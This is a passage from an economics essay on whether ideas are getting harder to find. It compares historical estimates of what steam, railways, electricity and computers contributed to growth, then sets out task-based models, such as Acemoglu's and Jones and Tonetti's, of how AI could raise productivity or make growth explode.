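research productivity = TFP growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing American investment in research and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is roughly the number of researchers that the money could have hired.

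From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5.3 percent a year. At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, doubling only every 16 years, and TFP growth slowed.

Most of the 41-fold fall in TFP growth per researcher comes from a 23-fold rise in the number of researchers. TFP growth itself fell by less than half. If much of the added spending had nothing to do with productivity, the calculation would exaggerate the decline.

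Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at narrower cases with better measures. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start of that period. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, and in most of the firms they studied. Cotton was an exception on one of two measures. Chip ideas got harder to find more gradually than most, with an estimated β of 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy. Research productivity for chips still fell quickly because firms increased their chip research so much.

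Research productivity fell for the whole economy, which suggests that inventing new fields has become harder. If it hadn't, growth could have continued by moving to new fields as steam, electricity and semiconductors each ran into diminishing returns, and research productivity for the whole economy should have held steady. Bloom and colleagues concede that the fall could have another explanation, that all the extra researchers may have gone into improving existing products, but they consider this unlikely.

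Critics also object to counting ideas as percentage improvements. Chip density rose about three-million-fold in 43 years, so a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The choice of unit matters less for the whole economy. According to Philippon, American TFP has risen by about the same amount each year since the 1930s. If the same yearly gain now takes 23 times as much research effort, each researcher adds about a twenty-third as much as before.

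The main recent criticism concerns the step from ideas to growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed patenting by all American firms for 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents did not explain fell. An earlier version (2025) also found little evidence of a common decline in high-quality patents across firms.

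A patent is an imperfect measure of an idea, since firms can also use patents to block competitors. But Fort and colleagues raise serious doubt about how much adding researchers would help. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, points out that if ideas are the constraint, the remedy is more researchers, including artificial ones. More researchers will help less if firms have trouble turning ideas into growth. In both accounts, the country now does much more research for similar or slower growth.

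Some of the missing growth may be unmeasured, because GDP may leave out many of the gains from research. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity* (2020) lists this among the caveats from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper.

### A straight line made of temporary parts

The theory does not require the contributions of schooling, employment, talent and research to add up to 2 percent growth in every period. Fernald and Jones warn that roughly constant growth does not show that the economy has reached its long-run path. The next table uses Jones's 2022 accounting to show how much growth would remain if the temporary sources stopped one after another and nothing replaced them.

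| Sources that have stopped | Yearly growth | Output per person in 50 years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 269 |
| Education | 1.5% | 211 |
| Education, employment | 1.3% | 191 |
| Education, employment, talent | 1.0% | 164 |
| All except population growth | 0.3% | 116 |

The economy would approach the limit in the last row slowly. If the share of people doing research stopped rising today, growth would fall gradually, because the stock of ideas would still be small relative to the number of researchers. With λ at 1 and β at 3, Jones's formula implies that the contribution from ideas would take 29 years to fall from 1 percent a year to 0.67 percent, halfway to its long-run rate. Forecasters were late to notice earlier slowdowns and could easily miss the start of this one.

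Some of the slowdown may already have begun. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002, and by 2.1 percent from 2002 to 2014. In Japan, its growth slowed from 3.3 to 0.5 percent. Jones also reports that TFP growth in American private business fell from 1.1 percent a year before 2003 to 0.6 percent afterwards. It fell more in manufacturing, where output is easier to measure, so free digital services that GDP misses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

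Population growth may not last either. Women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, below the roughly two needed to keep a population constant. If the number of researchers eventually falls, the theory implies that output per person stops growing.

Growth could also speed up if China and India did more research. Each has about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. If both went from producing no new ideas to producing them at the rich countries' rate, the number of researchers would triple. With λ / β at one third, output per person would eventually be 3^(1/3), or 1.44, times as high. Spread over 50 years, that increase would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, as much as the rising share of researchers has added since the 1950s. The remaining gain is smaller because China already does a great deal of research.

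Rich countries have unused talent too. Women made up 4 percent of American inventors named on patents in 1976 and only 12 percent in 2020. And if AI can do research, the number of human researchers may no longer limit how much research gets done.

β itself could change. The idea equation assumes that ideas get harder to find at the same rate for ever, which economists assume partly because it makes the mathematics tractable. Fernald and Jones sketch some alternatives. Ideas might become easier to find beyond some point, arrive in waves with each general-purpose technology, or run out. All of these are compatible with the growth seen so far.

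### Two readings of an unchanged growth rate

The American series starts in the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was just beginning to experiment with electric light. The combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet came later, and a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Several of these inventions also made research more productive. Yet Jones observes in his 2026 essay that none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

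One reading of steady growth is that no single technology matters much. Each affects only part of the economy, and if one had never appeared, people would have used or invented something else. The other reading is that growth would have slowed without each new technology. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) argues that an economy with only the steam engine or only electricity would soon have run into diminishing returns, and that it needed the next big idea to keep growing at 2 percent a year.

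The next table shows why the line fits both. In the first column, output per person starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year with a new technology in use. The other two columns show hypothetical paths without it. In one, substitutes keep growth at 1.95 percent. In the other, older inventions run out of uses and growth falls to 1.2 percent.

| Year | Observed | Without it, if substitutes exist | Without it, if older inventions fade |
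|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 121 | 113 |
| 25 | 164 | 162 | 135 |
| 50 | 269 | 263 | 182 |

By year 50, the technology has made people 2.5 percent richer if substitutes exist and 48 percent richer if older inventions fade. In that year its value is about 13 times as large in the second case. The observed column is the same in both, because

observed growth = growth without the technology + the technology's contribution

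The chart gives only observed growth, the left-hand side of the equation, so it cannot determine the two unknowns. A longer or more accurate series would measure growth more precisely, but it would not help divide that growth between them.

Growth can also stay steady while large inventions arrive. Suppose output per person would grow about 0.95 percent a year without them, and every 25 years a new technology raises it by 30 percent over the following 25 years. Each technology adds about 1.05 points to annual growth while it spreads, and the next begins to spread as it finishes. Growth stays at 2 percent throughout, even though each technology has a large effect on the level of output. If one failed to appear, growth would fall to about 0.95 percent for 25 years, and output would be permanently 23 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

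Both readings can be true, because each technology alone could have a small effect while all of them together have a very large one. If electricity had been impossible, engineers might have got much further with steam, gas and compressed air, and the loss might have been modest. If there had been no new source of power at all after 1870, they would have had no such substitutes.

In the 2025 talk, Jones says that in the pessimistic view, AI merely keeps growth at 2 percent for another 50 years. If growth would otherwise have fallen to 1.2 percent, keeping it at 2 percent produces the 48 percent gain in the table.

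### Evidence that could separate them

The research figures give a rough counterfactual of their own. If the number of researchers never changes and growth starts at g, the idea equation gives

growth after t years = g / (1 + β × g × t)

With β at 3.4 and TFP growth starting at 1.5 percent, growth would fall to 0.3 percent after 75 years. TFP would rise by about 60 percent, whereas steady growth of 1.5 percent would triple it. This supports the view that new ideas kept growth from fading, but only for research as a whole. The estimate of β comes from the same growth and research figures, so this calculation is not an independent test of that view.

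Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use more detailed evidence to ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Their model divides production into tasks that people or machines can do. Every task is essential, so slow progress on some holds back total output. In their scenario, machines keep improving at their historical rate, but no more tasks are automated. They estimate that without further automation, American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth from 1950 to 2023.

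The loss is so large because machines improve much faster than people, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year at least. That advantage raises TFP in proportion to capital's share of income, which averaged 35 percent. If machines were confined to the tasks of 1950, those tasks would become so cheap that capital's share would fall almost to zero, and further improvements in machines would barely raise TFP.

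The minimum loss of 87 percent depends on two uncertain inputs. The first is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If tasks are harder to substitute, the minimum loss falls to 57 percent. The second is the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true pace was half what they measured, machines' minimum advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the minimum loss becomes trivial. Jones and Tonetti also assume that freezing automation would not have redirected research, though they acknowledge that it probably would have.

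Even if the result is correct, it covers all automation since 1950, so it cannot show what computers alone were worth or whether something else could have replaced them. It is consistent with the view that growth needed a succession of new technologies.

Syverson links accelerations in growth to past general-purpose technologies, and the timing of these accelerations would be hard to explain if those technologies contributed almost nothing. But a burst of growth can have several causes, and total growth may not speed up when one technology spreads as another fades.

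Comparing firms or regions that adopted a technology early with those that adopted it late removes many of the shared causes, but also any benefit that reached both groups, such as a cheaper product or a new scientific method. If early adopters grew by taking customers from late adopters, the measured gain also includes that transfer.

The most direct way to estimate a single invention's value is to compare its cost with that of the best alternative available at the time. This requires detailed prices and quantities, and it measures how good the substitutes were. It is less suited to measuring the value of later inventions that depended on the first one, which could account for much of the first one's value if growth would otherwise have faded.

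## What steam, railways, electricity and computers added

Economic historians have compared railways with their best alternative more thoroughly than any other invention. They call the result a social saving, meaning the extra amount people would have had to pay for the same services without the invention:

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity bought at the new price

Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, a survey of the method, gives the example of a million people paying $8 for something that used to cost $10, which is a social saving of $2 million. Dividing the saving by national income gives a percentage of output, so the historian doesn't have to extend a growth trend.

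The formula usually overstates the benefit to buyers, because many of them would have bought less at the old price. Ford's production line cut the price of a Model T by $786 between 1909 and 1916, in 1916 dollars. Ford sold 577,036 of them in 1916, so Leunig puts the social saving at $453 million, or about 1 percent of American GDP. But if each 1 percent rise in price reduced sales by 1 percent, the benefit to buyers was about half the social saving. The error grows with the fall in price. For rail passengers in England and Wales in 1865, the social saving was 4.5 to 7.7 times the benefit.

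### Railways and their alternatives

A technology that is only slightly cheaper than its rivals can still replace them everywhere, so wide use does not prove high value. In the 1950s, many historians considered railways essential to American growth, and Walt Rostow called them "decisive". Robert Fogel disagreed, and in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) he calculated what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods between the same places without trains.

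The estimated saving from railways depended on what would have replaced them. If wagons had been the only alternative, the extra cost would have exceeded a third of national income. But with canals available, boats could have carried much of the farm produce that moved between regions, and the saving on that trade was only about 1 percent of national income. For shorter journeys, Fogel used maps to plan 37 new canals totaling 5,000 miles, assumed better roads, and left out farmland that would not have been worth cultivating without a railway. These changes reduced the saving within regions to as little as 0.8 percent of national output. Without them, and with all other freight included, the total saving was at most 4.7 percent.

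Output per person growing at 2 percent a year makes up a loss of that size in about two and a half years. The gain from railways, spread over the 60 years from 1830, when they were new, is about 0.08 percentage points a year, far too little to notice on a chart of output per person.

The 4.7 percent estimate may be too high for two reasons. First, Fogel used prices in place of costs, but a railway that cuts its prices without cutting its costs only transfers money from its owners to its customers. Second, Boyd and Walton pointed out in 1972 that people would have bought less transport at the higher price. Fogel accepted this, and calculated that allowing for it could reduce the saving on farm produce by 28 percent. The cost of the imaginary canals is also uncertain, because extra traffic might have raised it by causing congestion or lowered it by making larger, cheaper boats worthwhile.

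Paul David argued in 1969 that the true benefit could be ten times as large, because cheap transport allowed other industries to produce on a larger scale at lower cost. David named no such industries, but Leunig suggests the mail-order retailer Sears, which had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could not have served its customers nearly as well by canal. David's objection is right in principle, but one retailer is not much evidence for a tenfold error. Albert Fishlow used the same method with different assumptions and estimated a saving about twice as large as Fogel's. Even that adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over 60 years.

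Railways were worth much more where the alternatives were poor. Estimates of their value range from about 20 to 40 percent of national income for Mexico in 1910 and Brazil in 1913, compared with 4.1 percent for British freight in 1865. Britain and the United States already had good canals, while Mexico and Brazil had few. The comparison is rough because the historians made different assumptions. A country could also gain little because it had built few lines, as in China, where the estimate for 1933 is only 0.5 percent.

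### British steam, measured by growth accounting

A social saving describes a single year. To follow a technology over time, economists use growth accounting, which divides the growth of labour productivity among its sources. For one technology, the calculation is:

contribution = (income share of its capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (output share of its industries × their TFP growth)

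The first term measures the effect of giving each worker more of the equipment. The second measures efficiency gains in the industries that make the equipment or, for railways, run it.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied this method to Britain from 1760 to 1910. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, income from stationary steam engines was 2.2 percent of national income and steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, so the first term is 0.022 × 3.9, or 0.09 percentage points.

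Crafts estimated the second term as a social saving. After inflation, a horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the difference by 9.7 million horsepower gives about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 points a year. The two terms add up to 0.14 points a year. The table gives Crafts's results for the whole period, in percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

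| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam contributed most to growth between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years later. Early engines burned so much coal that waterwheels remained cheaper for many uses. In 1830, steam and water each supplied 160,000 horsepower, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. High-pressure engines needed less than half as much coal as Watt's, but they also needed better boilers, so they became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

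Over 150 years, steam's contributions raised output per worker by about 23 percent, with three quarters of the gain coming after 1850. That is a large gain, but it averages only about 0.14 percentage points a year. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the entire acceleration in British labour productivity growth to technological change and the investment that came with it, though steam's share was small.

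### Electricity and the layout of factories

Electricity had its main effect on American productivity in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* is the best-known account of this delay. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

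In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some energy. The larger gain came when firms gave machines their own motors and arranged them to suit the flow of work. Firms often had to wait to do this until an old factory was due for replacement. David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. This is a correlation, and the industries that bought the most motors may also have been modernising in other ways.

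Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used growth accounting to compare the contributions of British steam, American electricity from 1899 to 1929, and American computers. Compared with the earlier technologies, computers had already made a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995, when many economists were still trying to explain why it seemed so small.

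### Computers and the boom of 1995 to 2004

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity data. Oliner and Sichel (1994) argued that this was because computers were still too small a share of the capital stock to make much difference to total output. They expected the share to stay small, and concluded that rapid growth in computer spending would probably not raise output growth much.

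The pickup began about a year later. The next table shows Oliner and Sichel's later estimates, as Crafts reports them, for American business outside farming. Information technology (IT) here means computer hardware, software and communications equipment.

| Period | Labour productivity growth | From investment in IT | From making IT | IT total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
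| 1991–1995 | 1.54% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

Oliner and Sichel were right that IT capital's share of income would stay small. It rose only from 5.3 percent in the early 1990s to 6.3 percent in the last period. But investment sped up, and the figures imply that IT capital per hour worked grew by about 9 percent a year in the early 1990s and 16 percent a year afterwards. Growth accounting explained the past well, but it could not predict this acceleration.

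Economists disagree about how much of the boom to credit to computers. In the table, IT accounts for all of the speed-up after 1995. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) gave an earlier estimate of about two thirds. Later slides by Sichel use revised data and compare 1974–1995 with 1995–2004. They attribute only about a third of the speed-up to computer hardware and semiconductors. Software would increase that share, but the slides group it with research and other intellectual property.

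About half of the speed-up in the slides comes from TFP growth in the rest of the economy. Some of that may be due to computers, for example where a retailer used them to reorganise its warehouses, and some may not. Growth accounting can't separate the two, because it puts both in the residual.

The boom did not last. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, estimate that IT added 0.64 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth from 2004 to 2012. This was more than a third of the total, but slightly less than IT added from 1974 to 1995. Byrne and Carol Corrado later put the contribution from 2004 to 2014 at 1.4 points a year, more than twice as much, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2016).

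Estimates like these depend heavily on prices. If a computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, statisticians count that as a fall in the price of computing. If they underestimate the fall, they also underestimate how much computing power businesses bought, and so how much it contributed to growth. Byrne and colleagues suspected that official figures had missed much of the fall in chip prices after the mid-2000s.

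Price measurement also affects the comparison with steam, which Crafts measured in horsepower. Crafts estimates that American methods of adjusting for quality raise IT's contribution by a little less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Subtracting 0.2 from the figure for 1974 to 1990 leaves 0.48, still more than steam contributed in its best two decades. From 1974 to 2001, IT's contributions add up to about 30 percent, compared with steam's 23 percent over 150 years.

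### Why the gains come late and barely show

The accounting formula explains much of the delay. British steam power per worker grew by around 4 percent a year in both 1760–1800 and 1870–1910. But income from steam engines rose from 0.1 percent of national income in the first period to 2.2 percent in the second, so the same growth rate contributed about 20 times as much to overall growth. A new technology can improve quickly for decades while barely affecting overall growth because so little of it is in use.

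Railways followed the same pattern, but faster. From 1830 to 1850, railway capital per worker grew by almost 23 percent a year, enough to affect growth noticeably even though railways' share of income was tiny. By 1870 the network was large and investment had slowed, so railways' contribution to growth fell from 0.26 to 0.07 percentage points a year.

Firms also have to reorganise, as the factories did for electricity. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that every dollar spent on new technology leads firms to invest another $9 or $10 in training, redesigned work and other intangibles. Most of that investment does not count as output, so measured productivity can fall at first and rise later, a pattern Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve.

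The length of the delay depends on where the count begins. Computing took about 50 years to raise productivity growth noticeably, counting from the transistor in the late 1940s, but only about 15 counting from the personal computer in the early 1980s. The count for steam could likewise start with Watt's engine or with the earlier engine it improved on, which mines already used. Applying "the historical lag" to a new technology therefore requires choosing a starting year, as fitting a trend does.

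Even at their peak, gains of this size are hard to detect in total output. Steam contributed only 0.38 percentage points a year in its best two decades, less than the standard error of about 0.55 points given earlier for American growth averaged over 19 years. A declining contribution from an older technology can also offset the entire gain from a new one, so a steady growth rate is consistent with both interpretations of the trend.

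The computer boom was large enough to show up in the data, at least for labour productivity, but it lasted less than a decade. It is one of several small departures from the long-run trend since 1870.

### What the estimates leave out

To calculate a social saving, a historian needs an earlier price for the same service, but a new good may not have one. For example, nobody could buy an X-ray in 1870 at any price. A historian can instead compare the new good with something similar. Gerben Bakker compared cinema with live entertainment and estimated a social saving of 2.3 percent of American GDP in 1938. This estimate treats a film as a cheap substitute for a play and excludes anything that audiences could get only from a film.

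The method also misses the value of later inventions that depended on the first one. Modern computers would not exist without electricity, so a full estimate of electricity's value would include the value of computers. Adding a separate figure for computers would then count the same gain twice. Estimates for single inventions therefore can't simply be added up to get the value of all technology.

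The estimates also leave out benefits to other industries, unless these show up in the price or quantity of the technology itself. Crafts reports that earlier historians found few such benefits from steam before 1850. Inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. After 1850 the benefits may have been much larger, because better engines helped factories to grow and steamships cut the cost of trade. Including them would raise the estimates for steam but would not move its peak earlier.

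These omissions make the estimates too low, but growth accounting also has a bias in the other direction. It credits a technology with all the investment in it, although firms without steam engines or computers would have spent some of that money on other equipment, so Crafts says the method can't show how much slower growth would have been without the technology. The net error is unknown. The estimates are more useful for comparing technologies and dating their effects than for measuring what the world would have lost without them.

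### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use these histories to consider the future effect of generative AI. They distinguish inventions by how long they raise growth. The light bulb had a level effect. It made work easier and safer almost everywhere, but the direct gain was complete once every workplace had electric light.

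The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electricity, had a longer influence because it led to new products and factory layouts while the technology itself kept improving. Each gain overlapped with the next, which Baily and colleagues describe as a series of light-bulb effects. Such a series can keep growth high for decades, but only while follow-on inventions continue.

The microscope stands for inventions that make research more productive. Baily and colleagues expect these to produce a sustained increase in growth, but that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a new tool doubles every researcher's output, the growth rate of ideas in Jones's idea equation doubles at first, then gradually returns to its old rate. With β at 3, the stock of ideas ends up 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as large as it would have been, which is again a level effect. Growth stays higher permanently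 only if β is zero or the tool keeps improving.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Their best evidence is that the technology keeps getting better and cheaper. For example, the price of a given amount of computing on Nvidia's graphics chips fell 24 percent a year from 2007 to 2024.

The evidence on adoption is more mixed. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) report in an updated article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, that about 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026, up from roughly 9 percent in the 2025 paper. A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which covers mostly large companies, puts the figure at 88 percent.

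The 2025 paper reports that scientists' share of requests to Anthropic's Claude was about seven times their share of employment. But tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9 percent of all requests. These figures are already old for such a fast-moving technology, and they measure how much scientists use AI, not how much more they discover with it.

AI could spread faster than steam or electricity did, because most firms already have the computers and networks it needs. Wells reports that businesses are adopting it faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. Reorganising work may still take years. Wells also describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which almost 70 percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. The histories of earlier technologies make that result unsurprising at this stage, but they don't show that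 a large effect will follow, because a technology that never raised productivity much would look the same early on.

Baily and colleagues expect a "noteworthy" gain in the level of labour productivity but give no figure, and they consider a wide range of sizes and dates plausible. They also warn that the trend may already include the gains from earlier digital technology. If those gains are fading, AI has to replace them before it can raise growth above the trend. For example, if the 0.64 points a year that IT added from 2004 to 2012 disappeared completely, the 0.3 points that Wynne and Derr assumed for AI would replace less than half of the loss, and growth would still fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 percent a year.

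## Models in which AI changes the trend

A fitted trend line has no term for AI, so its forecast is the same whatever AI becomes able to do. Economists who want a forecast that depends on AI start from tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house. They make assumptions about which tasks machines will take over, how soon, and how much money this will save, then calculate the effect on output.

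### One formula, two sets of inputs

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same short formula to estimate what AI will add to TFP over ten years:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, and the profitable share is the fraction of those tasks that firms will find worth automating. The cost saving is the average cut in labour costs on those tasks, and multiplying it by labour's share of costs gives the saving in total costs. The table gives the inputs as they appear in the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

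| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The results differ tenfold, although no input differs by more than a factor of three. Someone who accepts Acemoglu's other numbers but thinks AI could affect 60 percent of the economy gets a gain of only 2.0 percent. Raising the profitable share to 50 percent as well brings it to 4.3 percent. To get from one estimate to the other, a reader has to disagree with Acemoglu about nearly everything. (The 0.12 points a year that O'Neill and colleagues took from Acemoglu is higher than 0.07 because it refers to output, which also rises with the extra investment that AI attracts.)

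The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result. When the cost of a task falls slightly, economy-wide productivity rises by the percentage fall times the task's share of spending. Those shares come from today's economy, so the approximation gets worse as the changes get larger. The formula also has no term for new products or faster research. It estimates a change in the level of productivity, and the MIT Stone Center notes that the yearly rate does not apply after the period ends.

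### Weak links

A cost can't fall by more than 100 percent, so in this formula, making a task free adds no more than the task's share of spending. In the 2026 essay, Jones explains that large improvements in technology can have such small effects because some tasks are weak links, meaning that they are essential, hard to replace, and limit total output however good the other tasks become. For example, computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which ones. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives the example of the iPhone, which Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell. Making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong may help little if the other three stay as they are.

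The production function behind this argument combines the output of each task, Y_1, Y_2 and so on:

Y = (Y_1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y_2^((σ−1)/σ) + ...)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output. With two tasks and a σ of one half, the function simplifies to Y = 1 / (1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2). When each task's output is 2, total output is 1. Raising the first task's output to 20 raises total output to 1.82, and no further increase in the first task can bring it above 2.

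Jones and Tonetti use this function to ask what unlimited software would be worth. If tasks with a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, then

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at one half, unlimited software would raise output by a factor of 1 / 0.98, or about 2 percent. The slides give a general rule that an unlimited amount of something raises GDP by its share of GDP, but this holds only when σ is one half. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain from software is less than 1 percent.

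The condition that "nothing else changes" implies that programmers sit idle after their old work becomes free. If the people and equipment instead move to other tasks and are equally productive there, the exponent becomes 1 / (1 − σ). The next table shows the gain in output under both assumptions, for software and for a second example from Jones and Tonetti, in which machines become infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of GDP.

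| σ | Software, nothing else changes | Software, people and equipment move | Cognitive work, nothing else changes | Cognitive work, people and equipment move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

The gain for software is small in every row, but the gain for cognitive work depends heavily on whether displaced workers move to other work. The weak-links argument is therefore more convincing for one industry than for an AI that can do most office jobs. The software example also assumes that the list of tasks software performs stays fixed. If software were free, it would presumably take over some work that people do now, and the 2 percent does not include that gain.

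The case for a low σ rests partly on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that favours 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ, because part of the measured substitution comes from giving machines new tasks.

Computers provide more direct evidence. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. We would expect this fall if σ is below 1. But the earlier rise shows that new uses can outweigh falling prices for several years, and AI could be in such a phase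 now.

### Two simulations of automation

Automating a fixed list of tasks gives a one-off gain, so to forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti let the number of automated tasks increase over time. In their model, research produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Automation raises output, and a fixed share of output pays for more research.

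They choose the model's parameters to match American data since 1950, including the share of tasks that machines perform, which ChatGPT estimated at 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They run the model forward in two versions. In one, automation continues as before, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they did in computer manufacturing. Jones calls this version "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

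According to the March 2026 draft, if automation continues as before, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the 2 percent growth trend. With rapid improvement everywhere, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These numbers are still changing. The gain for 2060 in the slower version was 19 percent in Jones and Tonetti's January draft and 15 percent in Jones's May slides. In the slides, Jones also raised growth in 2040 in the faster version to 13 percent. Jones and Tonetti called the estimates from ChatGPT the main "weak link" in the January results. The faster version also starts with growth at 4.2 percent, more than twice the actual rate in the latest data, so it is a thought experiment about a different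 economy, not the current path of the United States.

The size of the feedback explains the difference between the two versions. Suppose research spending rises by 1 percent. The extra ideas eventually raise output by some percentage, Φ, and part of that output goes back into research. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before. If Φ is above 1, each round adds more, and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 when automation continues as before and 2.06 with rapid improvement. When Φ is below 1,

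long-run growth of output per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, long-run growth is 19 percent a year. So even the cautious simulation is heading for extremely fast growth, but it takes so long to get there that the next 40 years look almost ordinary. The destination is also very uncertain. A Φ of 0.90 gives 9 percent and a Φ of 0.97 gives 32 percent, and 70 years of data can't measure Φ that precisely.

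Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. When automation continues as before, income follows almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from GDP which case applied.

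### When machines do the work and the research

Other economists expect the weak links to stop limiting growth much sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. They gave three reasons it might: AI workers can multiply as fast as companies can build computers, a larger workforce produces more ideas as well as more goods, and automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a burst of growth. They also weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules this out.

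The central step concerns diminishing returns. In an ordinary economy, giving each worker a second computer helps less than the first one did, so growth from investment alone fades. If machines can do everything that workers do, investment adds workers and equipment together, and doubling both doubles output. Growth then no longer fades:

growth rate of output = investment share × B − depreciation rate

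In Jones and Tonetti's model of a fully automated economy, B is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. With an investment share of 20 percent, a depreciation rate of 5 percent and a starting B of 0.4, the economy grows at 3 percent a year, no faster than their ordinary economy. But if better machines raise B to 1, growth is 15 percent, and if they raise it to 2, growth is 35 percent. A one-off improvement in machines therefore permanently raises the growth rate of a fully automated economy, whereas in an ordinary economy it raises the level of output but not the long-run growth rate.

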